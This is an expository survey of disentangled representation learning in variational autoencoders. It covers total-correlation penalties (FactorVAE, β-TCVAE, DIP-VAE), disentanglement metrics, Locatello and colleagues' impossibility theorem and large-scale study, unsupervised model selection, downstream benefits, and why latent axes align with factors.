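Vu and colleagues propose a remedy called the λβ-VAE, which adds λ times the squared reconstruction error to the cost. The usual Gaussian term divides the squared error by the decoder's noise variance, so errors add little to the cost when the variance is large. The added penalty does not depend on the noise variance. Their update equations imply that a direction of variance v avoids collapse when 1 + 2λv exceeds β, which for v = 1 and β = 4 means any λ above 1.5. In the linear simulations, a positive λ kept the latents informative even at β = 32.

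For the image datasets, each β-VAE was trained for 150,000 steps and then for another 50,000 with λ set to 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D-real, a positive λ improved the reconstructions and reduced the drop in MIG and SAP at high β.

Simply lowering β may give some of this benefit. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed noise variance s², adding the penalty is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2λs², so the λβ-VAE would be a β-VAE with a smaller KL weight. The equivalence is not exact for the decoders in the image experiments, which output pixel probabilities. Even so, the λβ-VAE needs to be compared with an ordinary β-VAE at its best β, because recovering information at a high β, where the ordinary model has already lost it, is an easier test. Vu and colleagues also caution that keeping information in the latents doesn't make it line up with the factors.

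### Very small weights in image generators

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, the most widely used descendants of the VAE, go to the opposite extreme and put very little weight on the KL term. They generate images in a compressed code and then decode the code into pixels. The autoencoder that supplies the code often has a KL term, but in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022), Rombach and colleagues give it a weight of only about 10⁻⁶. This number is not directly comparable with the β of a β-VAE, because their reconstruction loss differs from a plain log-likelihood. The small weight is clearly meant to keep reconstructions faithful, since a heavier penalty would blur them.

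At that weight, the KL term barely penalizes information in the code, so there is almost no pressure to switch latents off or to give each factor its own latent. The term mainly keeps the values in the code from growing arbitrarily large, which would make the code harder for the diffusion model to learn. The code is a grid of numbers that roughly preserves the layout of the image, so a property such as a person's age is spread over many positions. Users control these generators mostly through text prompts given to the diffusion model, and don't need single latents that they can name.

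## Penalising dependence between latents

In 2018, Kim and Mnih, and separately Chen and colleagues, traced the β-VAE's poor reconstructions to the fact that β multiplies the whole KL term. That term penalises both storing information and dependence among the latents, so raising β increases both penalties. Both papers proposed increasing only the penalty on dependence.

### Three costs in one term

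The argument uses the aggregated posterior, q(z), which pools the encoder's distributions for all N images:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ).

Picking an image at random and drawing z from the encoder's distribution for that image gives a sample from q(z). The distribution of latent j alone is q(zⱼ).

The KL term is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z) over images and draws of z. Because the prior treats the latents as independent, log p(z) is the sum of log p(zⱼ) over the latents. Chen and colleagues subtract and add back both log q(z) and the sum of log q(zⱼ), then group the terms:

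KL term = E[log q(z|x) − log q(z)] + E[log q(z) − Σⱼ log q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ E[log q(zⱼ) − log p(zⱼ)].

The three averages are:

- the mutual information between input and latents, which is the amount of information the code carries about the image;
- the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)), which is zero only when the latents are independent;
- the divergence of each latent's own distribution from its prior, summed over latents.

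For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats, and 0.4 gives only 0.09.

Suppose these two latents have a correlation of 0.8, each matches the prior when pooled over all images, and the encoder uses σ = 0.2 for both. The KL term is then 2 × 1.61 = 3.22 nats, of which 0.51 is total correlation and 2.71 is mutual information. Raising β from 1 to 4 adds 9.66 nats to the loss. About 8.1 of those nats penalise information about the image, and only 1.5 penalise dependence between the latents.

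Kim and Mnih argue that penalising the mutual information more heavily is neither necessary nor desirable, since an image's factors cannot be recovered from a code that contains too little information about it. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that the β-VAE succeeded because it penalises total correlation. Burgess and colleagues instead attributed its success to the limit on how much information the code can carry.

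The experiments only partly settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, and separately let the model learn its prior, which largely cancels the third penalty. Neither change made a significant difference, so the weight on total correlation seems to matter most. But lowering the mutual information penalty from its ordinary weight to zero doesn't show what raising it would do. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the role of mutual information as controversial.

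Both teams kept the ordinary VAE objective and added weight to the total correlation:

objective = ELBO − γ × total correlation.

Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, uses this objective. Chen and colleagues' method, β-TCVAE, weights the total correlation by β and the other two penalties by 1. Since the ELBO already subtracts the total correlation once, the two objectives are identical when β = γ + 1. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation.

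### Estimating total correlation from a minibatch

Computing q(z) exactly for a single z requires the encoder's distribution for every training image, and dSprites has 737,280 images. Kim and Mnih tried averaging over random batches of 10,000 images instead, but got negative estimates, which are impossible for a KL divergence. This happens because the encoder's distributions become narrow during training, so a z drawn from an image outside the batch usually falls where every distribution in the batch is close to zero.

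Chen and colleagues avoid this by making sure that the batch always contains the image that produced z:

1. Take M of the N training images and draw one z for each.
2. For each z, compute its density under the encoder's distributions for all M images, including its own.
3. Add up the M densities and divide by NM to estimate q(z).
4. Do the same for each latent separately to estimate q(zⱼ).
5. Average log q(z) − Σⱼ log q(zⱼ) over the batch.

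Dividing by M alone would give far too much weight to the density of z under its own image's distribution, because a random batch would rarely include that image. The extra division by N overcorrects for this. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, the batch size is 10, and the encoder distributions don't overlap. If z has density h under its own image's distribution, the true q(z) is h/1,000 but the estimate is h/10,000, so the estimated log q(z) is too low by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If all the distributions coincide, it is too low by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

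These errors don't cancel in the total correlation. Distributions overlap more along a single latent than across the whole code, so the estimates of log q(zⱼ) tend to be further below their true values than the estimate of log q(z) is. Subtracting them makes the estimated total correlation too high.

Much of the error doesn't affect training, because the factor NM only adds a constant to the logarithm and so leaves the gradient unchanged. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) likewise shows that the weighted estimate matches a more general estimate of entropy, apart from a constant. The gradient therefore equals that of a plain batch average in which each z comes from an image in the batch. Kim and Mnih had tried that version too, and found a trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction similar to the β-VAE's, whereas Chen and colleagues found an improvement.

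Chen and colleagues also derived an estimator whose average equals q(z). Its logarithm is still too low on average, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In preliminary tests, this estimator performed about as well as the simpler one.

### Estimating it with a discriminator

FactorVAE avoids computing densities. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. In each training step, Kim and Mnih do the following:

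1. Encode a batch of images and draw a z for each. These are real codes, drawn from q(z).
2. Encode another batch and shuffle each latent separately across it, so that a shuffled code may take its first latent from one image and its second from another. Each latent keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others.
3. Use the discriminator's output on the real codes to estimate the total correlation, and update the encoder and decoder.
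4. Update the discriminator so that it tells the two kinds of code apart better.

A discriminator that distinguishes real codes from shuffled ones can be used to estimate the total correlation. Given equal numbers of each, an ideal discriminator assigns z a probability D(z) of being real such that D(z)/(1 − D(z)) equals q(z)/Πⱼ q(zⱼ). The total correlation is the average logarithm of this ratio over real codes. If D(z) is 0.8 for some code, the ratio is 4 and that code contributes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, to the average. If the latents are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of codes, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the estimate is zero.

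On dSprites, Kim and Mnih found that the trained discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the discriminator's gradients were good enough to reduce it. Unlike β-TCVAE, the method also requires a second network with its own learning rate.

### Matching the covariance

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, had already proposed a simpler penalty. Their DIP-VAE pushes the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix, so that each latent has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The covariance of the aggregated posterior is the covariance of the means μ plus the average of the encoder's noise variances. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty only to the covariance of the means, while DIP-VAE-II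 applies it to the sum. DIP-VAE-I keeps every latent's mean varying, so if there are more latents than factors, it may split one factor among several latents. Both versions need only a batch average and no discriminator, but covariance measures only linear dependence. For example, if a is a standard Gaussian and b = (a² − 1)/√2, their covariance is zero even though a determines b.

### The FactorVAE score

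Kim and Mnih replaced the β-VAE score before comparing their method with the β-VAE, because the score can reach 100% even when the latents miss one factor. In their example, a model of drawn shapes has latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size but none for rotation.

The FactorVAE score works as follows:

1. Fix one factor at a random value, and make a batch of images in which everything else varies.
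2. Encode the images and divide each latent's mean by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the latent that varies least within the batch, ignoring inactive latents. It casts one vote for the fixed factor.
4. Repeat many times, and assign each latent to the factor for which it voted most often.

The score is the share of votes that agree with this assignment. In the model that ignores rotation, no latent stays constant when rotation is fixed, so the votes for rotation are spread across latents assigned to other factors. With four equally frequent factors, the model would score about 75% instead of 100%. The new score also takes seconds to compute, whereas the old one took about half an hour and kept rising the longer the classifier trained.

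MIG penalises a factor that occupies two latents, whereas the FactorVAE score doesn't, because both latents can be assigned to the same factor. Chen and colleagues compared MIG with the older β-VAE score on 200 β-VAEs and found one model that ranked above 75% of the others on the β-VAE score but above only 26% on MIG. Its position latents were mixed, and two latents rotated the shape in opposite directions.

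### Comparisons with the β-VAE

Kim and Mnih provide the clearest comparison at equal reconstruction error. On dSprites, with both methods at an error of around 45, FactorVAE (γ = 40) had a mean FactorVAE score of about 0.82 over ten random starts, compared with 0.73 for the β-VAE (β = 4). On Shapes3D, the best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515, compared with 3,570 for the β-VAE). Neither method reliably captured shape on either dataset.

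A FactorVAE and a β-VAE with equal reconstruction error aren't necessarily equally good in other respects. On dSprites, the best-scoring FactorVAE had a log-likelihood of −51.9, worse than the best-scoring β-VAE's −46.1. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE did better, with −3,520 against β-VAE's −3,534.

Chen and colleagues plotted MIG against the ELBO for a range of β, without matching reconstruction error. β-TCVAE offered the better trade-off, especially at high β, where the β-VAE's latents lost too much information. The best models had similar MIGs on dSprites, 0.53 for β-TCVAE and 0.50 for the β-VAE. β-TCVAE's main advantage was that training succeeded more often, though the lower half of its runs could still do poorly. FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE in the same tests on dSprites, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their use of fully connected networks. Kim and Mnih had used convolutional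 networks.

Kumar and colleagues used the SAP score. For each factor, it takes the single latent that predicts the factor best and subtracts the performance of the runner-up. The table gives SAP as a percentage, with the reconstruction error per pixel:

| Model | SAP, dSprites | Error, dSprites | SAP, CelebA | Error, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 4.2% | 0.0017 | 0.35% | 0.0876 |
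| β-VAE, β = 4 | 8.1% | 0.0032 | 0.48% | 0.0937 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 (dSprites) or 32 (CelebA) | 55.0% | 0.0113 | 3.72% | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 18.9% | 0.0018 | 3.69% | 0.0904 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weaker penalty | 21.9% | 0.0023 | 2.94% | 0.0884 |
| DIP-VAE-II, stronger penalty | 52.5% | 0.0079 | 3.93% | 0.1477 |

No two rows have exactly the same error, but DIP-VAE clearly loses less reconstruction quality for a given score. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-I nearly matches the score of the strongest β-VAE with 42% less reconstruction error.

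The CelebA scores also come closest to testing human concepts, because the labels are attributes that people recognise, such as wavy hair or a hat. All the scores are below 4%, which means that the best latent for an attribute was on average less than four percentage points more accurate than the second-best, so hardly any attribute had its own latent.

### From independent latents to meaningful ones

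FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE all assume that independent latents will be meaningful. The best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained models from 40 random starts at each value of β. Among β-TCVAEs, a lower average total correlation went with a much higher average MIG. The relationship was weaker among β-VAEs, which also had lower MIGs at the same total correlation, so independence can't be the only thing that matters. The factors in these datasets were independent by construction, which favours the assumption.

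To relax that condition, Chen and colleagues trained models on rendered faces that varied only in pose, with some poses up to four times as common as others. The models could still separate the two pose angles, but did so less often when the sampling was biased.

Concepts in photographs can depend strongly on one another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of beards, which are rare among the women in CelebA, so a penalty on total correlation penalises a model for having one latent for beards and another for gender. They also mention dependence that comes only from how the pictures were collected, such as when more of the men than the women are smiling. The penalty does not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

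Latents can also easily be independent without being meaningful, as with inactive latents and rotated Gaussians. Normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, are also trained towards independent latents, and they generally don't disentangle. The penalties in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE apply to sampled values, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the means often remain correlated.

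Chen, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*, object to requiring every latent to be independent, because a complicated property may not fit into one latent, and the penalty then splits it into pieces that only look like separate factors. They instead penalise dependence between groups of latents and let the latents within a group depend on one another. After training more than 100,000 models on five datasets, they conclude that separating every latent is usually not the best choice. Grouping gives up part of the original aim, though, because a single latent within a group need not represent anything a person could name.

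### Disputed estimates

Other researchers doubt the estimates of total correlation themselves. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) rejects both the discriminator estimate and the minibatch estimate as ways to compare models, because the first is too low and the second is biased. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that the discriminator estimate depends on how well the discriminator was trained. The minibatch estimate needs the encoder's noise, so it can't measure dependence among the means.

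Locatello and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian to the codes and compute its total correlation by formula. A high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low one doesn't establish independence, because the formula uses only means and covariances. According to the 2019 critique, this method is acceptable only for nearly Gaussian codes, and a slower estimate that uses many more samples is preferable.

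Dependence between latents is also harder to estimate when there are many of them. *Variational Autoencoder with Implicit Optimal Priors* (2018) notes that estimating density ratios with a classifier works poorly in high dimensions, though well enough for small codes. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) used such classifiers to estimate how far the aggregated posterior was from the prior in VAEs with 50 and 100 latents. Adding noise inside the classifier made it more confident and the estimate too high. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that even Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator of q(z) gets worse at estimating total correlation as the number of dimensions grows. Most of the models compared here had only about ten latents, so their success is weak evidence that the same penalties would work on much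 larger codes.

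## The impossibility proof and the study of 12,000 models

Even if total correlation could be measured exactly, independent latents might not match the factors behind the data. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method that uses only unlabelled data can guarantee a match for every possible dataset. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test how reliably existing methods disentangle factors in practice.

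### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to any vector z of two or more independent factors that has a probability density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, with two properties:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- The derivative of each new factor fᵢ with respect to each old factor zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere.

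The new factors are therefore also independent, but changing any one old factor changes all the new ones. Locatello and colleagues call the two sets completely entangled with each other.

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, meaning the probability of a value no larger than the one observed. The percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and they are still independent.
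2. Replace each percentile with the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors. It turns independent standard Gaussians into independent standard Gaussians, because the new covariance matrix is AAᵀ, which is the identity. Undoing the first two steps then restores the original distribution. Since the other steps only stretch or squeeze each coordinate separately, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to zⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times positive numbers, so it is nonzero because Aᵢⱼ is nonzero.

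A suitable matrix exists for any number of factors. One example is A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 whose first entry squared is α, with the rest of the squared length shared equally among the other entries. Every α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many functions f.

The conversion to Gaussians makes the proof work for other distributions. Rotating two uniform factors directly by 45° would turn their square of possible values into a diamond, so the new factors would no longer be independent.

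### An example with two factors

Suppose that drawings of a square vary only in horizontal position and size, both uniform between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the Gaussian values that correspond to position and size. A 45° rotation gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and converting these back to percentiles gives the new factors:

| Position | Size | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
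| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Moving the square from 0.50 to 0.90 without resizing it changes both new factors. Raising new factor 1 from 0.50 to 0.82 while holding new factor 2 at 0.50 moves the square right from 0.50 to 0.74 and shrinks it from 0.50 to 0.26.

Someone could make the same collection of drawings by choosing values of the two new factors at random, converting them to a position and a size, and drawing the square. Suppose a method learns one latent for position and one for size. Its code is disentangled if the drawings came from position and size, but completely entangled if they came from the new factors. The method receives the same drawings in either case, so its code cannot be disentangled in both.

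### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for every generative model with independent factors. A method could still work on the data that people collect if it is built to favour some solutions over others, in a way that matches how the data arose. Researchers call these built-in tendencies inductive biases. For example, a method that favoured simple decoders might recover position and size in the example above, because a decoder that uses the new factors must first unmix them.

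More data would not remove the need for such a preference. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that simple classifiers converge on the right answer with unlimited labelled data, but even unlimited unlabelled images are not enough to distinguish between the two sets of factors.

The theorem is also only about the distribution of the images. A VAE's ELBO also depends on how well the encoder can match the true posterior, so two models that produce the same distribution of images can have different ELBOs. This is part of the reason VAE training still favors certain axes.

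Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. When the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA has a unique solution apart from the order and scale of the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that the solution is generally not unique when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues describe their contribution as an explicit construction in which every new factor mixes all the old ones. Later work, including *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), looks for conditions beyond independence that restore uniqueness.

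### The design of the study

To test the methods, the team trained six of them: the β-VAE, its variant with gradually rising capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, such as values of β from 1 to 16, with 50 random seeds per strength. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Across seven datasets, this made 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models.

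The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it, Shapes3D, rendered cars (Cars3D) and photographs of toys (SmallNORB). The dSprites variants had coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. All models had ten latents and the same convolutional networks. The team chose the regularisation strengths before seeing any results.

### DCI, SAP and modularity

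The team scored every model with the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and three other measures, all computed from the means of the latents.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three properties that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed measuring in 2018. The study used only the disentanglement part, which works as follows:

1. For each factor, train a predictor that takes all the latents as input, and record how important each latent is to its predictions.
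2. For each latent, divide its importances by their sum, so that they form a distribution over factors.
3. Subtract the entropy of this distribution from 1, using units in which the maximum entropy is 1.
4. Average over the latents, giving more weight to latents with more total importance.

A latent that is useful only for predicting size contributes 1. If there are two factors and a latent's importance is 90% for size and 10% for position, the entropy is 0.47, so the latent contributes 0.53. If the importance is split evenly, it contributes 0.

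Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) is the gap between the best and second-best single latents at predicting a factor. If the best latent for size gives 70% accuracy and the next best gives 30%, the gap for size is 0.40. Kumar and colleagues originally used linear regression for continuous factors, but Locatello and colleagues treated all factors as categories and used a linear classifier.

Modularity, which Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer introduced in 2018, checks whether each latent is informative about only one factor. Let θ be the largest mutual information that a latent has with any of N factors. The latent's score is

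1 − (sum of its squared mutual information with the other factors) / (θ²(N − 1)),

and modularity is the average over latents. This measure can be lenient. If a latent has 1 nat of information about size, 0.5 nats about position and none about three other factors, it scores 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94 despite clearly mixing two properties.

DCI and modularity penalise a latent that captures several factors, whereas MIG and SAP penalise a factor that is spread over several latents. A code can therefore score well on one pair of metrics and badly on the other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, compares two models trained on Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the DIP-VAE-I had the higher DCI (0.94 against 0.77).

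Every score except modularity tended to rank models similarly. The agreement was strong on dSprites and two of its variants but mild on the other datasets.

### How much the choice of method matters

No method was consistently the best. Locatello and colleagues used regression to predict each model's score. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a poorly chosen strength outscored one with a well-chosen strength because of the seed.

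These averages cover a wide range. The method and strength together explained 72% of the variance in MIG on dSprites, but only 4% of the variance in the β-VAE score on Cars3D. The percentages also depend on which strengths the team tried, and the researchers acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other strengths. They trained DIP-VAE and β-TCVAE with batches of 64 images, while the original papers used 400 and 2,048.

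They acknowledge that most of the images were synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were all equally common. Independent factors are the easiest case for methods designed to find independent latents, so unusually difficult data is unlikely to explain the unreliable results. They also acknowledge that they did not vary the network architecture, the optimiser or the number of latents, so a different design might depend less on the seed.

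Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation among the sampled latents. But it raised the total correlation among the means, which all six scores use, substantially for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE and less sharply for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means, was the exception.

### Choosing a model without labels

Because the results varied so much, a user without labels would need another way to recognise a good model. The team first tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the estimated total correlation, which are all available from training. None tracked the disentanglement scores consistently across datasets.

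They then tested whether good settings carry over from one case to another. They picked a seed, a dataset and a score at random and found the method and strength that did best there. They then trained that combination from another seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the selected settings did at least as well, over 10,000 trials:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
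|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. The 80.7% shows that settings matter, but getting that advantage requires labels for the same dataset. Learning the settings on labelled drawings and applying them to other images helps much less. The longer version of the study added an eighth dataset and a seventh score and found nearly the same results, with 81.9% when the score and dataset stayed the same and 52.7% when both changed.

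### Agreement between training runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed comparing models with one another instead. They assume that disentangled models learn similar codes, while entangled models learn codes that differ from one another. If so, a model is probably disentangled if its latents reappear when training is repeated with other seeds.

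Their score, called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For each pair of models, it works as follows:

1. Encode the same images with both models.
2. Measure how similar each latent of one model is to each latent of the other, ignoring sign, since one model may encode size from small to large and the other from large to small.
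3. For each active latent, take its strongest match, square it and divide by the sum of all its matches.
4. Average these values over the active latents of both models.

A model's final score is the median over its comparisons. If every latent has one perfect match and no others, the score is 1. If two models each have two active latents, and one pair is a 45° rotation of the other, all four similarities are about 0.7 and the score is 0.49/1.4 = 0.35.

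The team tested UDR on 5,400 models, most of them from the study by Locatello and colleagues. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that need labels. This rose to 0.60 when UDR also compared models across different settings. The average correlation among the four label-based scores was only slightly higher, at 0.67. UDR also worked with few comparisons. In one test, its correlation with the β-VAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

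UDR doesn't contradict the theorem, because it relies on VAEs being biased towards certain axes. It measures whether training repeatedly finds the same latents, and those latents need not match human concepts. If every run on celebrity photographs produced a latent that mixed age with gender, that latent would raise the model's score. UDR also can't identify a single good model among bad ones, and it often gives higher scores to models that capture only some of the factors, because they tend to separate those factors more cleanly.

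One advantage of UDR is that it needs no predetermined list of factors. Colour can be described by hue and saturation or by red, green and blue, and Duan and colleagues argue that both descriptions are valid. With a score based on labels, a model does well only if it uses the description that the dataset's makers chose, even if its alternative is just as easy for a person to understand.

Locatello and colleagues later suggested that UDR could help select stable settings, but they still called unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem. The evidence supports using UDR to discard settings that give different latents on every run. Someone still has to look at the remaining latents to see whether they mean anything.

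### Learning from fewer examples

Researchers also hoped that disentangled latents would make later tasks easier to learn. If one latent holds an object's size, a program that uses the size can get it from that latent alone, so it should need fewer labelled examples.

Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from the latents. They defined efficiency as the accuracy after 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. On Shapes3D, however, higher DCI and MIG scores went with better efficiency for one type of classifier.

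This ratio is a flawed measure because a nearly useless code can score well. A code with accuracies of 30% and 33% has an efficiency of 0.91, while one with accuracies of 60% and 90% has only 0.67, even though it is more accurate at both sample sizes. The team noticed this effect in some models trained on the *Scream* backgrounds. They also cautioned that their models were not reliably disentangled, and that they had not tested other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness.

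*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reported a more positive result on a harder task, using puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of IQ test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. The solver has to work out which factors stay constant along each row and choose the missing image from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 VAEs on single images, then trained 3,600 networks to solve the puzzles using the VAEs' latents.

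Early in training, the networks learned faster from codes with high FactorVAE and β-VAE scores. The correlation was slightly weaker for DCI and much weaker for MIG and SAP, so having a separate latent for every factor seems to matter less here than having latents that don't mix factors. By the end of training, the advantage had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with VAEs that received indirect information about the factors, and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes.

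The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps. The networks saw 32 new puzzles at each step, so this "small" number of examples was 640,000, far more than most people who want to save on labelling would have.

It's also unclear whether disentanglement caused the advantage. A code may help because it contains more accessible information about the factors, whether or not each factor has its own latent. Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, tested several datasets, ways of learning the code and puzzle-solving networks. They found that this informativeness predicted performance better than disentanglement did, and concluded that disentanglement is not necessary for these puzzles. Since informative codes tend to be more disentangled, they argue that informativeness explains the earlier positive results.

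The 2019 experiment by van Steenkiste and colleagues does not rule out this explanation. They found that disentanglement predicted early performance better than reconstruction error did, but a code can contain everything needed to rebuild an image in a form that is hard for another network to use. They also found that codes from which simple classifiers could predict the factors led to better puzzle-solving, as we would expect if the informativeness account were right.

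Duan and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.8 between UDR and a measure of fairness, meaning that a classifier's predictions did not depend on a factor that should be irrelevant. UDR had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly COBRA, a reinforcement learning agent, learned from a model's code. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the highest-ranked model than with the lowest-ranked one. Better information in the code could again explain some of these correlations.

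### New combinations of familiar factors

A person who has seen red circles and blue squares can recognise a red square. One might expect a model that stores colour and shape in separate latents to handle new combinations just as easily. The β-VAE that generated an armchair with the base of an office chair seemed to support this idea.

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disentanglement helps models generalise to new combinations of factors, such as shape and position. The researchers left some combinations out of the training images, then tested whether VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs could reconstruct them. In an easy test, they removed only the dSprites images of ovals in one corner, within a limited range of sizes and rotations. All the models, including the entangled ones, could reconstruct these images. In a harder test,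 they removed every square from the right half of the image, while keeping squares on the left and other shapes on the right. All the models failed, and more disentangled models did no better. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, whereas disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

The team then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true value of every factor. Even with this perfectly disentangled input, the decoder could not draw the missing squares. Separate latents therefore aren't enough for recombination, because the decoder must also learn to handle combinations of values it has never seen. The follow-up paper, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), suggests that earlier successes may have come from easy tests that left only a few combinations out of the training data.

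The encoder's output can also be hard to use for new combinations. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers predicted features from the latents, either for randomly chosen test images or for images that combined familiar features in new ways. The results for the β-VAE varied greatly between features:

| Dataset and feature | Random test images | New combinations |
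|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 82% | 0% |
| dSprites, size | 66% | 62% |
| Shapes3D, shape | 96% | 33% |
| Shapes3D, size | 97% | 68% |
| MPI3D, shape | 91% | 89% |
| MPI3D, size | 77% | 4% |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the classifier had learned which shapes went with which other features and so always predicted a familiar combination. A classifier that relied on a separate latent for shape, with the same meaning in every image, would not make this mistake.

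Researchers still disagree about whether disentanglement helps with new combinations of factors. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that two studies of VAEs found either no relationship or a negative one, but asks whether codes that represent each factor with a vector instead of a single number could do better. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), more recent work by Montero's group found that highly disentangled models still fail when factors interact. Shape and rotation interact in dSprites, so a decoder can't learn what rotation does to one shape and apply it to another.

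## Why latent axes line up with factors

The impossibility theorem shows that unlabelled data cannot identify a unique set of independent latents. Yet VAEs trained on drawn shapes often learn one latent for size and one for each position coordinate, so something in the method must make these axes more likely than others. Rotating the latents leaves the ELBO unchanged if the prior is Gaussian and the encoder can output any Gaussian, so in that case the ELBO cannot explain the alignment.

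### Rotating the latents

Suppose a VAE trained on faces has one latent for head angle and one for hair length. If the encoder also rotated every code by 45° and the decoder began by rotating it back, the reconstructions wouldn't change, because the rest of the decoder would receive the same values as before. The KL term wouldn't change either, because a standard Gaussian prior is rotationally symmetric, so rotating the encoder's distribution doesn't affect its divergence from the prior. The new VAE would therefore have the same ELBO, although each of its latents would mix head angle with hair length. Rolínek and colleagues proved that this holds for every rotation and any rotationally symmetric prior.

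The argument requires an encoder that can output the rotated distribution. Suppose that for one image, the original encoder outputs σ = 0.2 for head angle and σ = 0.6 for hair length (variances of 0.04 and 0.36). After the rotation, both latents have a variance of 0.20, and their covariance has a magnitude of 0.16. An ordinary encoder can't output this distribution because its covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that all covariances between latents are zero. If the original distribution matched the true posterior exactly, the best diagonal substitute has a variance of 0.072 for each latent and lowers the ELBO for this image by 0.51 nats.

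A diagonal covariance makes some rotations of the latent space better than others. VAE designers adopted it to simplify computation, not to make the latents interpretable, so Rolínek and colleagues call the effect accidental.

### How noise favours orthogonal columns

The best rotation depends on how the encoder's noise affects the output. The decoder's Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output changes when each latent changes slightly. Each column corresponds to one latent and, for images, lists the change in every pixel per unit of change in that latent.

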